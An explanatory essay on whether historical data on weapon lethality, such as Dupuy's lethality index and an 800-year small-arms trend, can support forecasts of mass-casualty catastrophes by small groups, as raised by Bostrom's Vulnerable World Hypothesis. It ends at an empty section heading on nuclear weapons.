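# Weapons history as a guide to forecasting catastrophes caused by one person or a small group

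## The question and the forecasting method it tests

People have long recorded the range, explosive power and cost of weapons, and how many people die when armies and terrorists use them. Writers on catastrophic risk now use those records to argue about single-action catastrophes, meaning mass death that one person or a small group with modest means causes through one act or one small project. Some fear that technology is bringing such an event within reach. Others answer that weapons have improved for thousands of years and that the record shows no growth in what a few people can do with them. The dispute is partly about facts, which data might settle, and partly about method, in particular how far a record of past weapons can support a forecast.

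### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

The best-known statement of the fear is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who on 12 September 1933 read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead found that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

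In his telling, every defence fails. Szilard cannot keep the discovery secret because he has to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing. A government that bans nuclear physics has to close university departments, and the dismissed physicists speculate about the reason until some of them guess correctly. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. A state can stop glass production but cannot confiscate every shard. Nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities. In the milder ending, governments survive by using informers, constant surveillance and summary executions. In the harsher one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

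Bostrom generalizes from this story. He proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

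"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. A terrorist attack that killed a million people would be the worst in history but would fall far short of either threshold.

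Bostrom calls the danger in the glass-and-battery story a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify, which he illustrates with two cases that require the same effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and he thinks the case might not quite qualify. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team works for a year to produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. This case does qualify, and he expects that civilization would last only a few years under it. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult,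 and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

One attack or many smaller ones could reach the same threshold. Expected deaths are roughly *N* × *q* × *d*, where *N* is the number of people or groups who have the means, *q* is the chance that any one of them acts, and *d* is the number of deaths per act. In the bio-doom case, *d* alone exceeds 1.2 billion, so a single willing group is enough. In the easy-nukes case, each attack destroys one city. If each bomb killed five million people, about 240 attacks would reach the threshold. If 100 million people could build a bomb, that many attacks would occur if roughly one in 400,000 of them chose to make one. These numbers are only illustrative, and the economic threshold might well be reached first. Bostrom stresses that the attackers need not coordinate, and he thinks a large population would almost certainly contain the hundreds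 of separate attackers required.

The bio-doom release is a single-action catastrophe in the full sense, since one small project causes the whole disaster. In the easy-nukes world, each ruined city is a smaller single-action catastrophe, and civilization falls through many of them combined. Forecasting either route requires knowing the most damage a few people can do in one attempt, but the easy-nukes route also requires knowing how many people have the means and how often such people act.

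Bostrom's scheme puts war between states in a separate category, Type-2a, where powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. His example is a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, so that whichever superpower struck first would come through fairly well and the other would not. Frightened but otherwise ordinary leaders would be enough to start such a war. Type-2b covers slight harms that a great many people have reason to commit and that add up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 covers accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. A similar error about an experiment that could destroy the planet would end civilization without anyone intending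 harm. Data on war deaths or laboratory accidents may therefore be excellent and still reflect causes quite different from a small group that sets out to kill.

### Hanson's request for a data series

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to Bostrom's paper the year before the journal version appeared, in a blog post that took its title from the paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He granted that Bostrom does not claim that the present world is vulnerable. He was responding to wider warnings in the technology industry that smaller and smaller groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson was sceptical because he had yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend for any of these harms. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that an individual working alone can kill no more people today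 than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

This is a fair demand to make of people who assert a trend. Anyone who says that small groups are growing more destructive should be able to plot that change over time, or at least name the axes. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because a Type-1 vulnerability doesn't require a trend. A single discovery would be enough, even if the curve had been flat until the day before. The lack of a published series also doesn't show that nothing has changed, since perhaps nobody had compiled one.

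Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question and adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even if policing and government stay as weak as they are now. In Nielsen's experience, most technology enthusiasts assume this view without arguing for it. He also doubts that anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers every technology that could ever exist.

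Hanson and Bostrom are thus partly addressing different questions. Bostrom's hypothesis includes no date, so a person could accept it and still expect nothing terrible for centuries. A forecast gives the probability that an event of a stated size will occur within a stated period, such as the next thirty years. The past may be a good guide to that probability even though it is a poor guide to the full range of technologies that could ever exist. Forecasters have a standard procedure for using the past in this way.

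### Reference class forecasting

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) divided a forecaster's information into two kinds. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot of a novel, the age of a patient or the design of a bomb. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scarce and unreliable, and neglect distributional information.

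This habit makes plans too optimistic. A builder finishes on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. The builder ignores each possible mishap because it is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent hazards of 5 per cent each, it is about 40 per cent. A planner who works through the parts of the project tends to miss this. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take, without trying to guess what in particular will go wrong. They called the planner's method the internal approach and their alternative the external approach. These are now known as the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo were using the first term by 1993, when *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributed over-optimistic forecasts to "an inside view of the problem". The set of past cases is called the reference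 class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate.

The 1977 procedure has five steps. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated it with a publisher who wants to know how many copies a new book will sell.

1. Choose a reference class. Books by the same author are closest to the case but few. All hardcover novels are plentiful but too mixed. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
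2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Here the average book sells 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars. The publisher likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
4. Judge how predictable such outcomes are. The publisher expects to pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough index of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is zero for pure guessing and one for perfect foresight.
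5. Pull the estimate toward the class average in proportion: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The last step moves the forecast toward the class average. It should move further when the forecaster's past impressions have been less accurate. If predictability were zero, the publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book, however brilliant the manuscript.

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) turned the idea into a three-step administrative procedure. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the new one. For British roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 finished projects. Four-fifths of them overran their budgets by 32 per cent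 or less, so a road builder who will accept only a one-in-five risk of overrun should raise a £100 million estimate to £132 million. The builder may add less only if there is evidence that they estimate costs better than the people who ran the earlier projects.

Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable groups had fared. He said that about 40 per cent had given up, and he could think of none among the rest that had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his first estimate but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

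This evidence does not prove that the outside view is always better. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Later experiments support the general lesson, but the best-known applications are roads, railways and school projects, where forecasters err in a known direction. Planners are optimistic or distort their figures to win funding, and adjusting for past overruns corrects both errors. Forecasters of catastrophe have no established bias in one direction. Some may exaggerate a vivid danger while others dismiss an unfamiliar one, so a correction that works for optimistic planners will not necessarily work for them.

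Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent, a limit that bears directly on single-action catastrophes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) repeats the concession and adds that such failures are very few, which is plausible for projects such as bridges. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier given a good answer to the same objection. A fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly flagging many ordinary cases as exceptional, which is usually not worthwhile.

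Forecasters might tolerate many false alarms when a billion lives are at stake, but they still need to get the probability roughly right because acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing effective enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, which in the hardest cases means watching everybody all the time. Hanson worries about policy built around extreme and unlikely scenarios.

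### Base rates, trends and analogies

"Outside view" has become a loose term. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that people now use it to mean deference to experts, a dislike of strange ideas, or plain intuition. His impression is that only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class. He would drop the phrase and name the specific method instead. Three of the methods he separates are easy to confuse in arguments about weapons.

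A base rate is a frequency. If a river has flooded a town in 5 of the past 50 years, the base rate is 10 per cent a year, and a forecaster who applies it to next year assumes that conditions have stayed much the same. Extrapolating a trend means assuming that a past change will continue. If one of those floods came in the first 25 years and four came in the last 25, the rate has risen from 4 to 16 per cent, and a forecaster who thinks the rise is real will put next year's chance above 10 per cent. An analogy compares the new case with one or a few old ones, as in "Nuclear weapons surprised everyone, so the next weapon may too." Kokotajlo treats an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser resemblance.

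A base rate and a trend can lead to opposite forecasts from the same data. Suppose the deadliest attack by a small group killed 10 people in one period, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. The base rate for attacks that kill a million is zero in every period, so a forecaster who looks only at that rate will report no change. One who extrapolates the tenfold increases will predict an attack that kills a million three periods later. "No small group has ever killed a million people" and "small groups are not becoming more lethal" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other. Hanson's challenge concerns whether small groups are becoming more lethal.

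Forecasters can also combine a distribution of past cases with a trend. Kahneman and Tversky considered how someone in the 1970s might predict England's share of the world market for personal urban transport systems in 2000, a market with no history. They suggested starting from England's current shares across many technologies and then adjusting the whole distribution for the country's long-term trend in world trade. A forecaster could treat attacks the same way, starting from the distribution of past death tolls and adjusting it for any measured growth in what attackers can do, though the adjustment would be only as reliable as the measured trend.

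### Four tests for a weapons series

A forecaster can apply four tests to a series of weapons data before basing a prediction on it. A series that fails any of them is not evidence that the danger is rising or that it isn't. For example, rejecting a flat series because it has too few cases does not show that the danger is rising.

The series has to measure what the forecaster wants to predict. Weapons data record either destructive capability, which is what a weapon could do if used, or realised harm, which is the deaths its use has caused, and the two can differ greatly. Hydrogen bombs are the most powerful weapons in existence, but they have caused no deaths in battle because no country has used one in war. A series of explosive yields also leaves out the thousands of people and the national budget behind each bomb. A series of terrorist attacks has the right kind of attacker but records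 what attackers chose to do and managed to do, which may be well short of what they could have done. Sometimes a change of units helps. Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different fields are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by percentage overrun. Similarly, dividing deaths by the number of people needed to bring about the attack puts a lone gunman and a bomber crew with its supporting factories on one scale.

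The method needs enough past cases, which are hard to find for rare disasters. Flyvbjerg's 172 roads are plenty for a question about the typical road, but the worst tenth of the distribution rests on about 17 projects and the worst hundredth on one or two. Catastrophe forecasters care mostly about that last hundredth or something even rarer. Kahneman and Tversky said that estimates of extreme values cannot be reliable when data are sparse, and experts who fill the gap with judgment do badly. When people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time.

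Independence is easier to overlook, because many dependent cases look the same as many independent ones. Attacks cluster because an organisation repeats a method that worked, a war produces a hundred bombings, or a famous massacre draws imitators. Bostrom relies on imitation when he remarks that a nuclear attack on a city would put the idea in everybody's mind. If every pair among 100 cases has a correlation of 0.1, their average carries about as much information as the average of nine independent cases. Successive weapons are not independent either, since engineers build each model by modifying the last.

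Finally, the process that produced the past cases must still be operating. Records of road costs remain useful because people still plan and build roads in much the same way. The dispute over weapons centres on this test. A Type-1 vulnerability is by definition a technology that breaks with what came before, so a sceptic who cites a long record without catastrophe is assuming that no such break is coming. Nielsen adds that what a weapon can do depends on its surroundings as well as its physics. A pathogen that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems already recognise it. A record without catastrophe could therefore stop being informative even if nothing new is invented.

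Nielsen's example of an expert misled by a break from the past is Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well. His reference class was large, but every explosive in it got its energy from chemical reactions. People constantly claim that the world has changed, and the claim alone doesn't justify dismissing a record. A forecaster is entitled to ask what changed and how anybody knows. In 1945 the answer was that physicists had run a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

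## Measuring the lethality of weapons across history

Military analysts have compiled long data series on weapons, though none is quite what Hanson asked for. They were made to help armies plan for war, so most score the weapon alone. They are still worth examining because the available weapons limit how many people an attacker can kill, and few other sources can show a forecaster a trend over several centuries.

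The best-known series of lethality figures comes from *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO). Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel and military historian, directed HERO. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, the US Army wanted unclassified background for Project OREGON TRAIL, a set of 45 classified studies of tactical nuclear weapons. Twenty-one authors wrote 58 papers in a few months, and HERO warned that it could not promise a definitive result in that time. The report lists 18 major advances in lethality, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb of 1945. Dupuy wrote the annex that quantifies lethality.

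### The Theoretical Lethality Index

The Army defined lethality as a weapon's inherent capability to kill people or disable equipment in a given period. Dupuy therefore left out terrain, weather, morale, training and leadership, which differ from battle to battle. He scored a weapon by multiplying six numbers.

- Rate of fire is the number of effective strikes that the weapon can deliver in an hour under ideal conditions, with no allowance for running out of ammunition.
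- Targets per strike is 1 for a sword, an arrow or a bullet. For weapons that hit several people at once, Dupuy imagined men standing in a mass with four square feet each. A shell scores the area of its burst divided by four. A 12-pound cannonball scores 12, because he assumed that a ball would mow down one man for each pound of its weight.
- Relative effect is the chance that a hit puts the victim out of action. Dupuy used 0.2 for a sword, 0.8 for a modern rifle bullet and 1 for a shell.
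- The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards. It gives credit for hitting an enemy who cannot yet hit back.
- Accuracy is the chance that an aimed strike hits its target.
- Reliability allows for misfires, duds and faulty bowstrings.

For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the machine's speed in miles per hour, and added a bonus for its ability to survive hits. He considered deducting points for overkill, such as several bullets striking the same man, but decided against it.

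The longbow shows how the formula works. Dupuy credited an archer with 100 shots an hour, one target per shot, a relative effect of 0.3, accuracy of 0.8 and reliability of 0.95. The effective range is 250 yards, so the range factor is 1 + √0.25 = 1.5. The index is 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 34.2, which he rounded to 34. Without the range factor, the product would be about 23 men put out of action in an hour, if every arrow had a target. Dupuy meant the score only for comparing weapons, not as a literal count of victims.

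| Weapon | Theoretical Lethality Index |
|---|---|
| Sword, pike and other hand weapons | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early handheld gun) | 10 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle with conoidal bullet | 154 |
| Springfield magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| Second World War machine gun | 17,980 |
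| 16th-century 12-pounder cannon | 43 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| French 75 mm gun | 340,000 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 |
| V-2 ballistic missile | 861,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear airburst | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 661,500,000 |

Lethality scores rise enormously but unevenly. The arquebus scores less than a third as high as the longbow, and firearms overtake the bow only with the flintlock. Among weapons that one person can carry and use alone, scores rise about 39-fold from the sword to the magazine rifle. The very large scores belong to artillery, vehicles, aircraft and bombs, which depend on crews and whole industries.

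Much of the growth in scores also comes from Dupuy's assumption that the targets are men standing in a tightly packed formation, each taking up four square feet. The French 75 scores about 86 times as much as the 18th-century 12-pounder, although Dupuy gave it a lower rate of fire, 150 rounds an hour against 240. Its longer range explains a factor of about 2.2. Most of the rest comes from targets per strike, which rise from 12 to 675 because the shell bursts over 2,700 square feet of the formation. The nuclear scores depend even more heavily on this assumption. Dupuy ignored heat and radiation and divided the blast area by four square feet. The 20-kiloton bomb scores 48.55 million because that many men would fit into its blast area of about seven square miles.

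### Dispersion and falling casualty rates

No army stood that way once its enemy had high-explosive shells, as Dupuy knew. When he compared the index with casualties in actual battles, he did not find that weapons with a higher index caused more casualties. HERO estimated that a flintlock musket caused 0.139 casualties per day of battle in the Napoleonic Wars. The magazine rifle, with an index nearly 17 times as high, caused 0.060 in the First World War and 0.088 in the Second. A Napoleonic 12-pounder caused 23.6 casualties a day and a 105 mm howitzer 20.1, although the howitzer's index is about 160 times as high.

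These battlefield figures are rough. Dupuy relied on what he called "rather scanty evidence" when he attributed 30 per cent of Napoleonic wounds to edged weapons and divided the rest equally between cannon and small arms. For the world wars, he split bullet wounds equally between rifles and machine guns, a choice he acknowledged was arbitrary. The report is also inconsistent about the American Civil War rifle, which has 1.84 times the lethality of the Napoleonic musket in the text but nearly the same lethality in a table. Errors of this size are too small to obscure a 160-fold increase.

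Dupuy extended the comparison in his 1980 book, *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare*. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* summarizes his finding that weapons have become more lethal since antiquity, and especially quickly since the mid-19th century. But he also found that the average share of an army that becomes casualties in a day of combat has fallen since 1600, with notable exceptions in the 19th century. His main explanation was that soldiers changed how they fought, above all by spreading out.

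The 1964 report measures this with a standard force of 100,000 men. The force's total lethality is the sum of the index scores of all its weapons.

| War | Area held by 100,000 men (square miles) | Lethality total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 8.05 | 5.5 |
| American Civil War | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| First World War | 140 | 232.8 |
| Second World War | 1,727 | 1,280.5 |

From Napoleon to the Second World War, the force's lethality rose 233-fold and the area it held rose 215-fold. A Napoleonic army had about 12,400 men per square mile, and an army corps of 1944 had about 58. If soldiers were evenly spaced, a shell burst covering 2,700 square feet would have hit one or two of Napoleon's men but would usually have missed everyone in 1944. Real soldiers bunch together, so this exaggerates the contrast, but it shows how spreading out can cancel most of a gain in firepower.

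Dupuy saw a rule in the table. In the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, when he thought tactics suited the weapons, the area in square miles was a little under 1.5 times the lethality total in millions. In the other two wars it was well below the total, and he concluded that those armies had not yet adapted and had suffered casualties as a result. Four wars are weak evidence for a rule, particularly when two of them need a special explanation. Faster transport, as well as fear of enemy fire, led armies to spread out. Trucks moved reserves at 15 miles an hour in the Second World War, while earlier reserves had walked at two, so commanders could hold more ground and still reach it with reserves.

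Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute later tested the idea on more battles. In the institute's *Lethality, Dispersion, And Mass On Future Battlefields* (2018), he tentatively concludes that dispersion barely changed from 1600 to 1815 and that firepower did not drive it, that armies spread out in proportion to the growth in firepower from 1815 to about 1920, and that from the Second World War they spread out faster than lethality grew. Lawrence measured dispersion by the length of a unit's front, because he could not tell how deep the unit's area was or how evenly men filled it. The institute's *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat* (2017) notes that, on this measure, the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War show about the same dispersion, although weapons improved considerably between them. Dispersion therefore cannot explain the fall in casualty rates before 1815, and it explains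 the later fall only roughly.

The fall in casualty rates was uneven. In the 1964 tables, the losing side in a battle of the Thirty Years' War had 30 per cent of its men killed or wounded and the winner 15 per cent. These figures fell to 16 and 9 per cent by the wars of the French Revolution, then rose to 20 and 15 per cent under Napoleon. The tables give 20.5 and 18 per cent for the world wars, but this apparent rise is unreliable because the figures come from heavily engaged American units on some of their worst days, in the Meuse-Argonne in 1918 and Normandy in 1944, rather than from averages over whole battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy’s Verities* (2019) gives a better comparison. It reports that loss rates in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 were much like those of intensive Second World War battles, and that both were below those of the First World War.

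Armies also grew, and a large army loses a smaller share of its men because many of them never reach the fighting. In hard-fought battles between 1630 and 1811, forces of 8,000 to 9,000 lost 18 per cent of their men and forces of more than 130,000 lost 10 per cent. The casualty rate can therefore fall while the number of dead rises.

Even with these reservations, realised harm clearly did not rise in proportion to destructive capability. A Napoleonic army lost 15 per cent of its men or more in a typical battle. Multiplying that share by the 233-fold growth in the lethality total would have predicted that an army in 1944 would lose 35 times as many men as it had. A forecaster therefore cannot reliably infer from a steep rise in what weapons can do that more people will die, or from a flat or falling death rate that weapons have stopped improving.

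The falling rate is weak evidence about attacks on civilians. Soldiers learned to disperse over the course of many battles, and they had officers to order it and years to rewrite the manuals. HERO found that 15 to 20 years usually passed between a weapon's invention and its adoption, and full use came later still. People in cities live and work close together and cannot spread out as an army corps does, so they are closer to Dupuy's packed formation than to troops on a modern battlefield. A catastrophe caused by a single action would also end before anyone could learn from it and adapt.

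### An 800-year trend in small arms

Most of the weapons at the top of Dupuy's table are of no use to a lone attacker. Infantry small arms are more relevant because one person can operate them. In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), Kott, Perconti and Leslie of the US Army Research Laboratory examined more than 120 of these weapons, mostly from western Europe and the United States, and fitted curves to data from about 1200 to 2015. Their list runs from longbows and crossbows through muskets to assault rifles. It leaves out pistols and submachine guns, which soldiers carry as supporting weapons, and machine guns that need an assistant to carry the ammunition.

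They were looking for a trend like Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Muzzle energy, the kinetic energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, was the obvious measure to try, but it shows no regular trend. The masses and velocities they list give about 113 joules for a longbow arrow of 1180, about 3,350 for a ball from a Brown Bess musket of 1722, and only about 1,660 for a bullet from the M27 assault rifle of 2008. Range and rate of fire also changed irregularly.

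Kott and his colleagues therefore searched for a composite that does rise smoothly, which they call a figure of regularity. They assumed that it has the form

*F* = *k* × *V*^a × *D*^b × *M*^c × *R*^d

where *V* is muzzle velocity in metres per second, *D* is maximum effective range in metres, *M* is projectile mass in kilograms and *R* is the maximum number of shots per minute. They then assumed a growth curve and had the computer choose the exponents and the curve together, so that the two matched as closely as possible. Two analysts named Alexander and Nelson had used the method on jet engines in 1973, but only with exponential growth. Kott and his colleagues tried five curves.

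| Growth model | How the growth rate behaves | R-squared | BIC | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Exponential | Constant | 0.942 | −303 | 0.133 |
| B. Quadratic exponential | Rises steadily | 0.955 | −326 | 0.112 |
| C. Cubic exponential | Rises with the square of time | 0.950 | −315 | 0.179 |
| D. Double exponential | Rises exponentially | 0.955 | −318 | 0.114 |
| E. Piecewise exponential | Constant, with one change in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 0.153 |

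R-squared is the share of the variation the curve accounts for. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, measures fit but penalizes extra parameters, and lower values are better. The forecast error is calculated from curves fitted only to early data.

Model E wins on both R-squared and BIC. Kott and his colleagues nevertheless chose model B as the best overall, citing its simplicity along with all three statistics. They had already set aside plain exponential growth because it gave the rate of fire an exponent of 0.02, as if eight centuries of effort to make weapons fire faster had achieved almost nothing. Model B gives

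*F* = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × *V*^2.0 × *D*^2.35 × *M*^0.61 × *R*^0.39

and the growth law

log₁₀ *F* = 1.0 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

Range has the largest effect on a weapon's lethality figure. Doubling the range multiplies the figure by about five, while doubling the rate of fire adds only about 30 per cent. The growth law implies that the figure was doubling roughly every 180 years in 1300 and every 22 years by 2015.

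Models B and E describe the past about equally well but lead to quite different forecasts. Under model B, improvement has accelerated smoothly since the Middle Ages and will continue to accelerate. Under model E, weapons improved at one rate until the 1830s and have improved at a faster one since. The 1830s are a plausible date for the change because the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse breech-loading gun all date from around then. A forecaster who accepts E should project the current rate forward and acknowledge that another break could come, but has only one earlier break from which to estimate its date or size. An analyst in 1820 who assumed constant growth would have failed to predict the acceleration.

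The reasons for preferring B are not strong. BIC already penalizes complexity, so citing B's simplicity as a separate reason counts it twice. B has the smaller forecast error, but part of that test uses data only up to 1800, which can't be used to estimate a growth rate after 1832, so any model with a break in that year was bound to forecast poorly.

Kott and his colleagues used model B to forecast a logarithm of 6.97 for 2050, against 6.18 for the best weapon in their data, a roughly sixfold improvement. They then asked whether known research could produce that improvement. A 10 per cent gain in velocity would add 0.08 to the logarithm, computerized aiming that extended range by 70 per cent would add 0.54, and a bullet 80 per cent heavier would add 0.16. The total is 0.78, close to the 0.80 they needed. The match is less impressive than it looks, because they had put the possible gain in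 range at anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent, which gives totals from about 0.65 to 0.95.

Comparing the formula with real weapons also suggests a slowdown. The curve passed 6.18, the logarithmic score of the best weapon found, in about 1991. By 2019 it stood near 6.55, more than twice that weapon's level. Nearly half of the improvement forecast for 2050 would only bring real weapons up to the curve's 2019 level.

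### A measure chosen for its regularity

An obvious objection is that Kott and his colleagues selected the measure because it rises regularly, so its regular rise cannot be a discovery about weapons. Velocity and range both increased greatly over the 800 years, and a fitting procedure that can choose the exponents will give weight to whichever variables make the curve smooth. The exponent for rate of fire ranges from 0.02 to 0.92 depending on the growth model, so the measure changes with the hypothesis. Each of the five R-squared values therefore describes a fit to a different set of points.

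The forecast-error column is evidence that the regularity did not come only from the fitting, since such a regularity should have broken down on weapons left out of the fit. Kott and his colleagues fitted the exponents using only weapons that a forecaster in 1800 could have known, then compared the result with the weapons of 1800 to 1900 and of 1800 to 2015. They also did this for a forecaster in 1900, using the weapons of 1900 to 2015 for the comparison. Model B's error, averaged over the three trials, is 11.2 per cent.

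This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The forecaster of 1800 is imaginary, and the real forecasters already knew about the assault rifle when they chose the four properties, the form of the equation and the list of curves. The 11 per cent error is also larger than it sounds. It must be a percentage of the logarithm, since individual weapons lie much further than 11 per cent from the curve. The M27, for example, comes out at less than half of the curve's value for its year. At a logarithm of about 6, an 11 per cent error is a factor of between four and five. The trials support the claim that small arms kept improving at an increasing pace, but the curve is still too imprecise to date anything.

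The figure also does not measure killing power. Kott and colleagues leave open whether it measures performance, and they warn that raising it will not by itself make a better weapon. Dupuy's score rises by a factor of 1.4 from the longbow to the flintlock musket. The newer formula gives a factor of about 38 from the longbow to the Brown Bess, almost entirely because it squares the muzzle velocity, which Dupuy did not use. The inputs also differ. Dupuy gave the longbow an effective range of 250 yards and the musket 100, while Kott and colleagues put both at 75 metres. Whether individuals appear to have become much more dangerous by 1722 therefore depends on which measure is used.

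### Criticism of lethality scores

American defence analysts had run into this problem decades earlier. By the 1970s they routinely gave each weapon a firepower score, added up the scores for a whole force, and used the totals in war games to estimate casualties and movement. In *Models, Data, and War*, a report for the US Air Force, J. A. Stockfisch (1975) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, criticised this practice in detail. His main objection was what he called the weighting problem. To produce a single total, somebody has to decide how many riflemen equal a tank and how many tanks equal an aircraft, and nobody knew enough about war to do that. He thought better data would help but would not make the method sound.

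HERO's standard corps for the Second World War shows what he meant. It has 30,738 riflemen and 265 tanks. By the index, the tanks supply about 46 per cent of the corps's lethality and the riflemen less than 2 per cent. Yet the same report attributes 15 per cent of casualties in that war to rifle bullets, and its entry for the casualties a tank actually caused per day is a question mark. Almost half of the corps's total lethality therefore comes from a weapon whose effect in battle Dupuy could not estimate. The 233-fold rise in lethality since Napoleon and its close match with dispersion both depend on that total.

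Stockfisch found the underlying data weak too. The ballistics figures contained large uncertainties, and there were hardly any results from realistic field trials. One organisation would take another's untested model output as fact and use it as an input, and a laboratory estimate made for one purpose would turn up in a study with quite a different one. He advised anyone who came across such a number to ask whether it came from a physical measurement or a model, and if from a model, whether anyone had tested it. Dupuy's index is the output of a model. To his credit, he labelled several of its inputs as arbitrary, but those labels are easy to leave out when redrawing the table as a chart.

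Fifty years later, the British government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a tenfold increase in the British Army's lethality and recommended developing a way to measure it. Reynolds and Watling (2026) took up that task in *Measuring Lethality*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. They define lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it suffers casualties. This is easy to calculate after a battle but hard to predict before one because, unlike Dupuy's "inherent" lethality, it depends on the enemy as well as the weapon.

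Reynolds and Watling think a single number is dangerous because it hides the one input that may be missing. An army can have excellent missiles and run out of them in the opening phase of a war. It can also have drones in any quantity and still face targets that small ones cannot damage, as happened in Ukraine. They propose four separate measures:

- overmatch, the share of a force's vehicles and other main weapon systems that can threaten the targets they are meant to fight;
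- potential, the most damage a unit could do given its chance of a kill, its ammunition, its rate of fire and how quickly it finds targets;
- endurance, how long a force can keep fighting before it is exhausted;
- efficiency, the damage done for the cost of each munition.

Only potential resembles what Dupuy tried to measure, but it includes the time spent finding a target, whereas he assumed that a victim was available for every blow. Reynolds and Watling calculated none of the four because the data needed for a valid calculation are not public.

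## Nuclear weapons as a break in the series

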